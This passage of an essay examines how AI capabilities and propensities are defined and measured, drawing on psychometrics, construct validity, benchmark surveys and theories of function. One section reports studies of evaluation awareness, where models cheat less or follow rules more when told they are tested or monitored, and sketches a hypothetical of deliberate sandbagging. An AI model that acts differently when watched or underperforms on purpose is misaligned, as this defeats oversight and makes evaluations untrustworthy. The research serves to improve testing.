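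System B's flat line shows that length doesn't cause B's failures, so the tester should vary something else. Perhaps half of the questions at each length spelled the numbers out in words, and B failed on all of those.

Voudouris and colleagues sketch, without reporting any data, how a tester might properly measure a system's arithmetic ability. They suppose that success depends on the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and how complex the carrying is. The tester varies these features and estimates the probability of a correct answer for each combination. Success might collapse after a certain number of steps or decline slowly as problems get longer, or long numbers might reduce success only when there is a lot of carrying. The tester can report all the probabilities or a summary, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

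The tester must define these features before looking at the results. If "difficult" just means "what this system gets wrong", saying the system fails on difficult problems doesn't explain its failures. Voudouris and colleagues make this criticism of statistical methods that infer difficulty only from scores.

They also hope to use such curves where testing is too dangerous. Engineers extrapolate from smaller loads to estimate how much a material can bear, so they don't have to destroy it. Similarly, a tester might vary the complexity of harmless chemistry problems and extrapolate to harmful ones that share their structure. Voudouris and colleagues admit that the main scientific difficulty is finding features that the harmless and harmful problems have in common. System A illustrates the risk of extrapolating, since someone who had tested it only up to four digits would have no reason to expect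 the collapse at five.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues use the same formula for both but distinguish them by which features of the context affect them. A capability varies with demands, the features that make a task harder, while a propensity varies with incentives, the features that make a system more or less inclined to do something it may be able to do.

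Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. The tester varies how much moral justification the user gives for a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether the prompt suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. None of this affects how hard it is to write the answer. The tester records how often the system gives disallowed procedural advice, and the resulting curve describes its propensity.

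Giving forbidden instructions is a strange behaviour to use as a measure of honesty, because a system could give entirely truthful instructions or refuse with a lie. The curve would describe a propensity to give disallowed advice under pressure, which is worth knowing, but calling it honesty requires a further argument. The formula requires testers to state v, but it doesn't show whether they have named v correctly.

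Voudouris and colleagues note that a system can also be too honest for some tasks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) build their account on this idea in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

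They model the chance of success as

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is a single number, the system's level of the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The number a sets how steeply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the curve so it reaches 1 in the middle. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the curve only rises. This is the usual curve for a capability, so their model treats capabilities as a special case.

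Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four traits: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used written instructions to push each model towards one extreme or the other in seven graded steps. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9, although it was only 0.60 for GPT-4o's introversion. The models' parameters stayed the same, so a measured propensity belongs to a model together with its instructions.

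Knowing the propensities helped a little in predicting which questions a model would get right. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to a predictor that used only capability demands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on. On benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

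### Discarding failures

The worked count invites suspicion because M got only 57 of 100 sums right, and the protocol raised this to 95% by excluding 40 failures as sums M hadn't tried to do. If a wrong answer were the evidence that M wasn't trying, the protocol would exclude every failure by any model.

Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test avoids the crudest version of this circularity. The tester fixes the test in advance and applies it without checking whether an output is correct. The test can also remove successes as well as failures, as it did with the copied answers. But it still favours correct outputs, because they are easier to repeat.

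A model might get any sum right 70% of the time and otherwise output a random wrong number. On 100 sums, it gets about 70 right. When the tester rewords the questions, the model repeats about 49 (70%) of those correct answers but hardly any of its 30 wrong ones, because it is unlikely to pick the same wrong number twice. The test counts only repeated answers as attempts, so it removes nearly every error, and the model scores close to 100% on what is left.

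Even if this case shows that the test is faulty, the definition can still hold. Harding and Sharadin call their test coarse and offer it as only one way of applying the definition. The best explanation of this model's behavior is that it adds but often slips, so its errors should count as failed attempts. A better test would check whether the outputs as a group follow the true sums. It would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for telling slips from non-attempts, because a tester who decides case by case can produce almost any score.

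A model that never attempts a task raises a different problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so successful that no prompt could make a model even attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They consider also requiring that some route to the result be practically available to the model, and suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to take that route. This would give the intuitive answer, but it would also make what a model can do depend partly on what it tends to do.

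### Capabilities that match in every condition

Suppose one model adds two-digit numbers by carrying, and another looks up the answer in a table of all 8,100 sums. They give the same output for every pair, however the tester words the question. Whether they have the same capability depends on how we define capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two possible definitions. Under the first, a model has a capability over a set of inputs if its outputs match the right function on those inputs, so both models can add two-digit numbers. Under the second, a model has the capability if some circuit inside it performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active, so perhaps only the model that carries can add them.

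Three-digit sums would separate the two models, but they would test a wider claim. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a harder case, where two capabilities might produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Understanding a language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together could be such a pair. Their behavioural test can't distinguish these, so they suggest looking inside the model.

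A defender of dispositions needn't treat this as a defect. If no possible condition would make two systems behave differently, nobody who relies on their outputs will ever notice a difference. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin. They say that if he used a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. Voudouris and colleagues add that testers can learn how a system's success depends on the task without knowing the mechanism that produces that success.

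This answer is convincing for someone who wants to know what a system will do, but much less so for someone who wants to know how it works. A claim about how a system works needs a success condition that refers to the model's internal states. Researchers also never observe every condition, so they know only that two systems have behaved the same way so far. Knowing how each one works may be the best guide to when their behavior will differ.

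### Deciding which changes are relevant

Both accounts require the tester to know which changes to the context matter, and that depends on how the tester has described φ. Replacing "+" with "plus" is irrelevant if φ is adding, but it would be relevant if φ were reading mathematical symbols. For some activities, there may be no irrelevant changes. Harding and Sharadin mention translation, where any change to the input may alter the right output.

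Whether a feature of a prompt is a demand or an incentive also depends on the choice of v. Longer numbers are harder to add, so length is a demand when v is the capability to add. In the same prompt, length is an incentive when v is the propensity to use a calculator against the rules, because longer numbers make the calculator more tempting.

Harding and Sharadin also limit the test to changes that could occur where people will use the model. If every user writes in English, the tester shouldn't translate the question into Finnish and count a changed answer against the model. So before testing, someone has to decide who will use the model and for what. Suppose one tester wants to know whether M can add for an English-language homework site, and another whether it can add for an international bank. They will reword the question differently, and may reach different verdicts about the same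 weights. The truth of an ability claim therefore depends partly on its purpose, even on an account that defines capability without mentioning purpose.

### When the test is one of the conditions

If a model's behaviour depends on context, it may depend on whether the context looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This poses a special difficulty because testers can vary other conditions, such as the number of digits in a problem, but can't run a test without testing the model. They can only make the test look like ordinary use, or study records of ordinary use.

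In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked twelve models which were tests. AUROC, here the chance of ranking a random test above a random ordinary record, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Scores also depended on the questions asked, and using the same set for every model lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08.

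Li and colleagues say they measured the capability to recognise a test when asked, not the propensity to consider the matter unprompted and act on it. The two can move in opposite directions. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When testers asked after the interaction, the newer version identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for the older one. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who looked only for spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognising tests.

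It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites one group of researchers that found little effect in openly available reasoning models and another that found awareness made a model refuse more requests. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, for almost every model tested, a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias that the model's values introduced into its answers.

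Even closely related models can respond differently to the same cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post presented as tentative, describes a task in which Anthropic's Fable models sometimes cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one artificial environment, so they are weak evidence about cheating in general, but they are a clear example of a propensity that varies with a cue.

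Cues about monitoring, which Voudouris and colleagues included in their honesty example, can have large effects too. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule requiring them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The researchers told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rule more often when told about monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The gap also varied with the value, though the researchers couldn't fully separate this from differences in how they had worded the rules.

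The most informative comparison involves real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in one of OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations during ordinary work. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect models to behave better when tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was about respecting warnings, the ordinary cases came from records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

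The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. According to Infobae, they respected the warning in 46.1% of all test runs, compared with 61.3% of runs where the model's reasoning identified the right objective and 22.8% where it supposed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model looking for planted instructions might well mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also intervened directly by telling models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong objective shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

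This is close to the invented case of 57% and 95%. In many of the failed runs, the model's output was arguably directed at something other than what the testers intended. Whether those runs count depends on whether the claim covers all runs or only genuine attempts. The tests were only approximately matched to ordinary cases, as Infobae notes, and six models from one company are a small sample.

For capabilities, the greater worry is that a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The perturbation test can't detect sandbagging that is consistent. Suppose M adds perfectly but outputs the true sum plus one whenever a prompt looks like a test. Its output changes with the numbers and stays the same when the tester rewords the question, so M appears to be trying to add and failing. The conditional analysis still correctly implies that M can add, because M succeeds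 in some background conditions, namely those that don't look like a test. But the tester has to find such conditions, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is getting harder with each new model.

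## Capability as a theoretical construct behind the scores

Suppose a model gives wrong sums when a prompt looks like a test but correct sums elsewhere, and a tester still says that the model can add. The tester is inferring an attribute behind the scores that would explain both results. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct.

It makes little difference whether we treat the ability to add as a construct, because everybody agrees on which sums would show it. But people expect a good reasoner to do well at logic puzzles, legal cases and mathematics, and nobody can list all the inputs that require reasoning. A tester who wants to vary the relevant conditions therefore needs a theory of what reasoning is.

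Psychologists also disagree about what it takes for a test to measure a construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three influential accounts of construct validity, which he calls nomological, inferential and causal. Each implies a different rule for deciding whether two tests measure one capability or two.

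### Sweating palms and the network account

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs only this correlation. One who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition.

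In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers find him, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that X measures ambition. None of these results is a perfect sign of anxiety, but they support the claim that X measures it because a theory of anxiety fits all of them.

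Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network. It is a system of laws that connects constructs with each other and with things people can observe, and a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in quite different ways, but they call both temperature because the two are the same quantity in their theory. Bridgman would have counted them as two concepts because the procedures differ. By the same rule as in the physics example, a test of syllogisms and a test of number sequences could both measure reasoning even if they shared no questions.

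One word can also stand for two constructs. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks, while another also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Similarly, two researchers may draw different conclusions from the same evidence about whether M can reason, because they disagree about whether applying a memorised solution is reasoning.

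The scope of a construct can change with the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The investigator then finds that a block puzzle, explained in mime, depends heavily on the same factor, and has to reconsider that conclusion.

Suppose M does well on syllogisms and badly on sequences. One of the tests may be faulty, the theory that reasoning underlies both may be wrong, or the tester may have run the experiment badly, perhaps with a harness that cut off long answers. If the theory is wrong, a researcher may split reasoning into a deductive and an inductive capability. Cronbach and Meehl then require new data to test the revised theory, because the researcher may only have fitted it to the oddities of the first results.

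The network can also set bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then a tentative estimate is that creativity accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%, of the variation, and at most 84%. Someone who built a reasoning benchmark could do the same calculation with a test of recall.

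All this takes a lot of work, which psychologists have often not done. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A construct with few known laws also has a vague meaning. Cronbach and Meehl accept this and say that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was.

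### Validity as a property of conclusions

Samuel Messick's inferential account, proposed in 1989 and later refined by Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), Messick objects that the traditional division of validity into separate types leaves out the values implied in a score's meaning and the social consequences of using it.

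A law firm might read that M scored 90% on a test of syllogisms and conclude that M would do about as well on other syllogisms. From this it might infer that M can reason deductively, then that M can find bad arguments in a contract, and finally that the firm can let M check contracts without a lawyer. The score may be good support for the first conclusion but almost none for the last. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last also depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

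The inferential account has no explicit rule for counting capabilities. The rule that fits it best treats two claims as ascribing the same capability if they license the same further conclusions. Under this rule, a logician who says that M can reason, and expects only correct syllogisms, is making a different claim from the law firm.

A person needs some idea of what reasoning is to know which conclusions follow from "M can reason". Freiesleben objects that the inferential account offers little help with this, and points out that Kane himself thought conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. The objection is fair, but even a good theory of reasoning wouldn't determine how many missed errors the law firm can accept.

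### Something that causes the scores

According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat exists and makes mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how an attribute produces scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

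On the causal account, the syllogism and sequence tests measure one capability only if the same attribute produces the scores on both. A correlation between the scores doesn't show this. Reading and arithmetic scores could be correlated across a school because richer parents pay for tutors in both, and reading and arithmetic would still be two skills. For M to be able to reason, something in M, its reasoning ability, must affect its scores on both tests.

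Freiesleben doubts that anyone can defend this for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition.

Addition shows that finding a mechanism may not be enough to count capabilities either. Freiesleben cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The definition is compatible with two readings of "adding". If the word names the mechanism, a model that adds using trigonometry lacks the capability that schoolchildren learn. If it names something more abstract that trigonometry and carrying have in common, a defender of the causal account has to say what they share besides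 giving the right sums.

One could identify a capability with the matching behaviour instead of with an inner attribute. Freiesleben replies that behaviours generally don't cause each other, since a model's success on syllogisms doesn't cause its success on sequences. That leaves only statistical relations between behaviours, which is close to the network account.

A stricter defender of the causal account could say that without a real attribute there is nothing to measure, and that we should use words like "reasoning" only for humans. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such words help people describe and predict what models do. That is a good reason to keep using them for models, but the defender can accept it and still deny that anyone has measured reasoning in a model. Freiesleben's argument is mainly that there is little evidence for the attribute, and people can coherently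 claim that something exists before they have good evidence for it.

### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben recommends the network account because it doesn't require constructs to exist as inner attributes and gives them more content than the inferential account does. He wants researchers to draw up the network first, then build and check a benchmark for each task in it. They would then combine the task scores into capability scores and test whether these relate to each other as the network predicts.

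For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed for people. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom level, such as saying what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, each of which is a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who do well in one area tend to do well in others. According to the theory, good reasoners should also have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben adds, from other work in psychology, that reasoning should be independent of emotional intelligence.

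Freiesleben borrows a theory of human cognition because it is mature and has strong empirical support, and because it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what people understand by the word. Someone who hears that a model can reason will tend to expect what they would expect of a person who reasons well, including a decent memory. Freiesleben concedes that applying this theory to models is a big assumption, and that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other capabilities than to a person's.

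There are good reasons to doubt that the relations between human abilities will hold for models. People share a biology and, within a country, much of their schooling, whereas a developer can train a model on a million logic puzzles and hardly any number sequences. Some human abilities also lack a clear counterpart in models. A model's speed depends on the chips it runs on, and how much information it can keep available during a task depends partly on the harness. OpenAI's models scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved their earlier reasoning, which means that much of their working memory in these tests was a background condition rather than part of the model, as it would be part of a person.

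Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. He thinks we should usually suspect the benchmarks first, since machine learning researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. This is reasonable for a single odd result, but as a general policy it would protect the human theory from the evidence most likely to refute it for models.

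If the mismatch persists, researchers can revise the network, but on this account that also changes the meaning of "reasoning". The word would then fit models better but no longer mean what it means for people, so Freiesleben would lose his second reason for starting with the human theory. If researchers keep the human network instead, they may have to conclude that a model with excellent scores on every reasoning task doesn't reason in the human sense.

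The human theory is still useful as a list of expectations to check. Readers who are told only that M can reason will probably keep all their ordinary assumptions, but if they are also told that M has a poor working memory, they know which ones to drop.

### What benchmark makers do

Freiesleben's advice depends on benchmark makers first saying what they want to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often they do. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM" narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. They used a language model to cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

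For each paper, the reviewers answered the same questions about what phenomenon the benchmark was meant to capture, what tasks and metric it used, and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Its tasks are school word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the right answer.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
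| Treats it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Since some benchmarks had no definition at all, only about four in ten had one that most researchers would accept. Reasoning was the largest category, with 18.5% of the benchmarks. Barely a third of the papers compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, so most gave readers no direct way to see whether scores on two "reasoning" benchmarks correlate.

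Small differences between these percentages don't mean much. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But correcting a moderate number of reviewer errors would be very unlikely to raise the 16% to a majority. The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that developers run privately.

The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to define the phenomenon being measured, say what it excludes, and measure any components separately. Where there is no agreed definition, it can help to say what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

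They also recommend measuring only the phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can be hard for a model to produce. A tester can measure the formatting skill separately, or let the model try again, before concluding that the model reasons badly. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, give an example of a question that measures the wrong thing. A benchmark for harmful stereotypes included the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, which is true, so a model that favours it may simply be well informed.

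Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers sample questions that represent the whole task and report the limits of any dataset they reuse. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This is harmless with human competitors, who can generally handle larger numbers too. But they warn that the exam wouldn't predict how well a language model does with larger numbers, which models struggled with. Reusing the exam to test models assumes, without checking, that these two abilities go together in models as they do in people.

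### From a concept to a claim

A word like "reasoning" goes through several stages before it becomes a number. Wallach and colleagues (2025), whose work Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, describe, take their account of the stages from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by "reasoning".
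2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as drawing the conclusions that follow from stated premises.
3. The indicators are what a tester will observe, such as the share of 500 syllogisms that a model gets right.
4. The scores are the results for particular models, such as 90% for M.

Wallach and colleagues criticise people who evaluate AI for not separating the choice of a definition from the choice of a measure. Separating them makes it easier to count capabilities. Two testers who share a definition but use different questions have two tests of one capability, and can ask which test is better. If their definitions differ, they are testing two capabilities with the same name, and better questions won't make them agree.

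Salaudeen and colleagues think a construct needs relations to other constructs as well as a definition. But they also want to learn what they can from imperfect tests, and they start from the claim being made. A claim may be about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, as in "M answers most of the questions in this algebra textbook", or about a construct, which nobody can measure directly, as in "M can reason mathematically". The further the claim goes beyond what someone measured, the more evidence it needs.

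Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers have used it to support much larger claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the same work, cites Anthropic's statement that its Claude models show "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Salaudeen and colleagues compare each of three increasingly broad claims with the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

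| Claim about a system with a high GPQA score | Further evidence the claim needs | What the GPQA paper offers |
|---|---|---|
| It answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds in other settings | Questions written by experts, on which experts beat non-experts, but no comparison with similar tests |
| It answers specialised scientific questions in general | The score predicts results elsewhere, such as in real graduate exams | Experts' scores as a standard, but no such predictions |
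| It has general reasoning ability | The score reflects reasoning, and not knowledge or memorised answers | A comparison with people who could use Google, though with limited time |

The same score thus supports claims about three different capabilities, but to very different degrees. Someone who rejects the third claim needn't dismiss the test, because it can still be decent evidence for the first.

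Many useful predictions need no construct. If scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on a textbook's algebra questions, a teacher can use that relationship without deciding whether either set of questions measures "mathematical reasoning". A construct becomes necessary when nobody has checked whether the scores predict the outcome of interest. To predict performance in medical diagnosis from GPQA scores, for example, a person might argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning overlaps with medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces good diagnoses. Each step relies on a law in a network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit network for AI constructs is still missing. Until researchers supply one, the direct way to find out whether M diagnoses well is to test it on diagnosis.

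### When a benchmark changes the concept

Researchers who use a benchmark for long enough may start to think of the capability as whatever the benchmark rewards. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that this happens in a loop: people take a high score as evidence of the capability, developers build systems that score well, and the success of those systems gradually changes what people mean by the capability. He distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Goodhart's law assumes that the measure drifts away from a fixed capability. In his loop, what people mean by the capability changes too, so nobody notices the gap.

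He proposes an audit in four steps:

1. State the claimed capability.
2. Identify the theoretical assumptions about what the capability requires.
3. Work out what those assumptions demand of a system and its environment.
4. Check whether the proposed test can distinguish a system that has the required mechanism from one that only imitates it.

A test fails the last step if a system without the mechanism can pass, or if the test can't single out a system that has it. Kalaitzidis lists several ways this can happen. In "proxy substitution", for example, a system passes by exploiting statistical regularities in the test. In "context blindness", the test never varies the setting, so it can't distinguish a general competence from a solution to one task.

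Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for systems that learn autonomously. They would judge such a system partly by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a human. Their paper also draws on cybernetics, in which learning means continuously correcting errors using feedback from the environment. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could get the same result without such feedback if its earlier training let it learn quickly. He proposes interrupting the feedback during the test, which should make a system that depends on it adapt less well.

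This is good experimental practice, and the causal account calls for it, because the tester changes the supposed cause and looks for a change in the result. The general demand, that testers exclude every possible imitation, is harder to meet. A lookup table can pass any test whose questions its maker knows in advance, so no published benchmark could meet that demand. Testers can still exclude particular imitations. A table of all ten-digit sums would need about 81 quintillion entries, so if M gets a random sample of them right, it isn't using a complete table. The sample wouldn't show whether M adds by carrying digits or by using trigonometry, and a tester would have to look inside M to find out.

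The mechanism to look for depends on the theory chosen in the second step. Kalaitzidis says that the traditions in his example give partly incompatible accounts of learning, and that some deny that competence can be separated from its setting. A system could therefore pass an audit based on one tradition and fail an audit based on another. He treats such disagreements as findings, which is fair as long as nobody reports one audit's result as settling whether the system learns.

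His account of the loop also needs a qualification, because a measure can change a concept for the better. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged heat by touch and accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. Later they trusted the thermometer over touch, with good reason, because samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading and the readings fitted a theory of gases. A benchmark that comes to define "reasoning" would deserve the same trust if its scores showed comparable regularities.

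Cronbach and Meehl also report a check from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, it is a poor one. Testers could apply this check to AI models by training one on a benchmark and seeing whether it also improves at related work outside the benchmark. Kalaitzidis supports his loop with an argument and one worked case, but no measurements of this kind.

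He says people should reject his audit if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests derived from it. He also limits the audit to claims about how a system works. A bookkeeper who asks whether M can add usually wants to know only whether it will get the shop's sums right, so the audit would not apply.

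## Capability as fitness for a purpose in a context

If a capability is fitness for a purpose in a context, "M can add" is incomplete until someone says what the adding is for. The bookkeeper wants M to add well enough to keep the shop's accounts. A teacher may want M to show a pupil stuck on 27 + 38 where the carried 1 goes. If M only answers "65", it could meet the bookkeeper's need but not the teacher's. Two claims therefore ascribe the same capability only if they agree on the activity, the purpose and the context.

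This view draws heavily on the idea that we should classify things by their function. But "function" has three senses, and we can classify the same thing differently depending on which one we use.

### Three senses of function

In one sense, a thing's function is what its makers built it for, or what natural selection favoured it for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends a historical account of this kind in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). She bases an item's function on its history rather than its present properties or dispositions, largely because some items can't perform their functions. A badly damaged heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping.

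A function of this kind is not a capability. A calculator with a faulty chip has the function of adding but can't add. Conversely, language models can do many things that nobody built them to do.

A function can also be what a particular output is directed at. Harding and Sharadin need this sense when they ask whether an output is directed at adding. Answering that question requires knowing how the system's output would change if the input did, but not knowing the system's history. *The Things We Do*, a book on the psychology of purpose, similarly treats the behaviour of people and animals as purposeful when they vary their actions to achieve a certain outcome. For example, a driver who takes another road when the usual one is closed is trying to get home rather than just following a route.

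In the remaining sense, a function is what something brings about in a wider system. In the philosopher Robert Cummins's well-known account of this kind, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole can do. The anthology *Nature's Purposes* places his paper among the non-historical approaches. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter's role in an email system.

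A single filter can have a different purpose in each of the three senses. Suppose developers build it to catch junk mail but train it on the messages that one employee has deleted. Its labels then serve to predict what this employee would delete. If the employee used to delete complaints, the filter's effect in the office is that complaints go unread.

### Classing acts by form and by function

People who study animal behaviour can class acts by their form, meaning the movements involved, or by their function. B. F. Skinner trained rats to press a lever for food. A rat can press with its left paw, its right paw or its nose, but Skinner counted these movements as one response because they all work the lever. The same movement can also serve different functions. A person who raises an arm may be greeting a friend or bidding at an auction, and a film of the arm wouldn't show which.

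Millikan asks what counts as behaviour in *What Is Behavior?* (1995), and in *Explanation in Biopsychology* she explores the thesis that psychology classifies beliefs, desires and the like by their biological functions, which evolutionary history determines. On this approach, it's hard to tell what an animal is doing by examining only the animal. In *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller reports that Millikan considers evolutionary explanations of behaviour incompatible with individualism, roughly the view that psychologists can classify an organism's states without looking outside the organism. He replies that she has misunderstood why such explanations mention the environment, and he defends "narrow" functions that individualists can accept.

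Testers of language models make the same choice, often without noticing. A grading program that accepts "57" but rejects "fifty-seven" classifies outputs by form, while a tester who accepts both classifies them by function, which here is to give the sum. Few people would object to the tester's approach, but it is more controversial whether the same text can be two different acts, as a raised arm can.

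### Screwdrivers and paint cans

A definition that makes usefulness part of capability comes from applied ontology, a field that writes shared definitions so that, for example, hospitals and manufacturers can combine their records. In *Capabilities*, Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues define the term to fit Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used scheme of very general categories. They invite users of the scheme to criticise the definition and don't yet recommend adding capability to the scheme's existing dispositions, functions and roles.

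| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A potential that a thing has because of its physical make-up and can lose only by changing physically | An apple's potential to float |
| Function | A disposition that explains why the thing exists, through design or evolution | A screwdriver's disposition to drive slotted screws |
| Capability | A disposition in whose realisation some organism or group has, or once had, an interest | The screwdriver's disposition to open paint cans |
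| Role | Something a thing has because of its circumstances and can lose without changing physically | A hammer's role as a paperweight |

On this account, every function is a capability, but many capabilities are not functions. A screwdriver can open paint cans, although nobody made it for that purpose. People want to open paint cans, which distinguishes this disposition from others the screwdriver has that nobody cares about.

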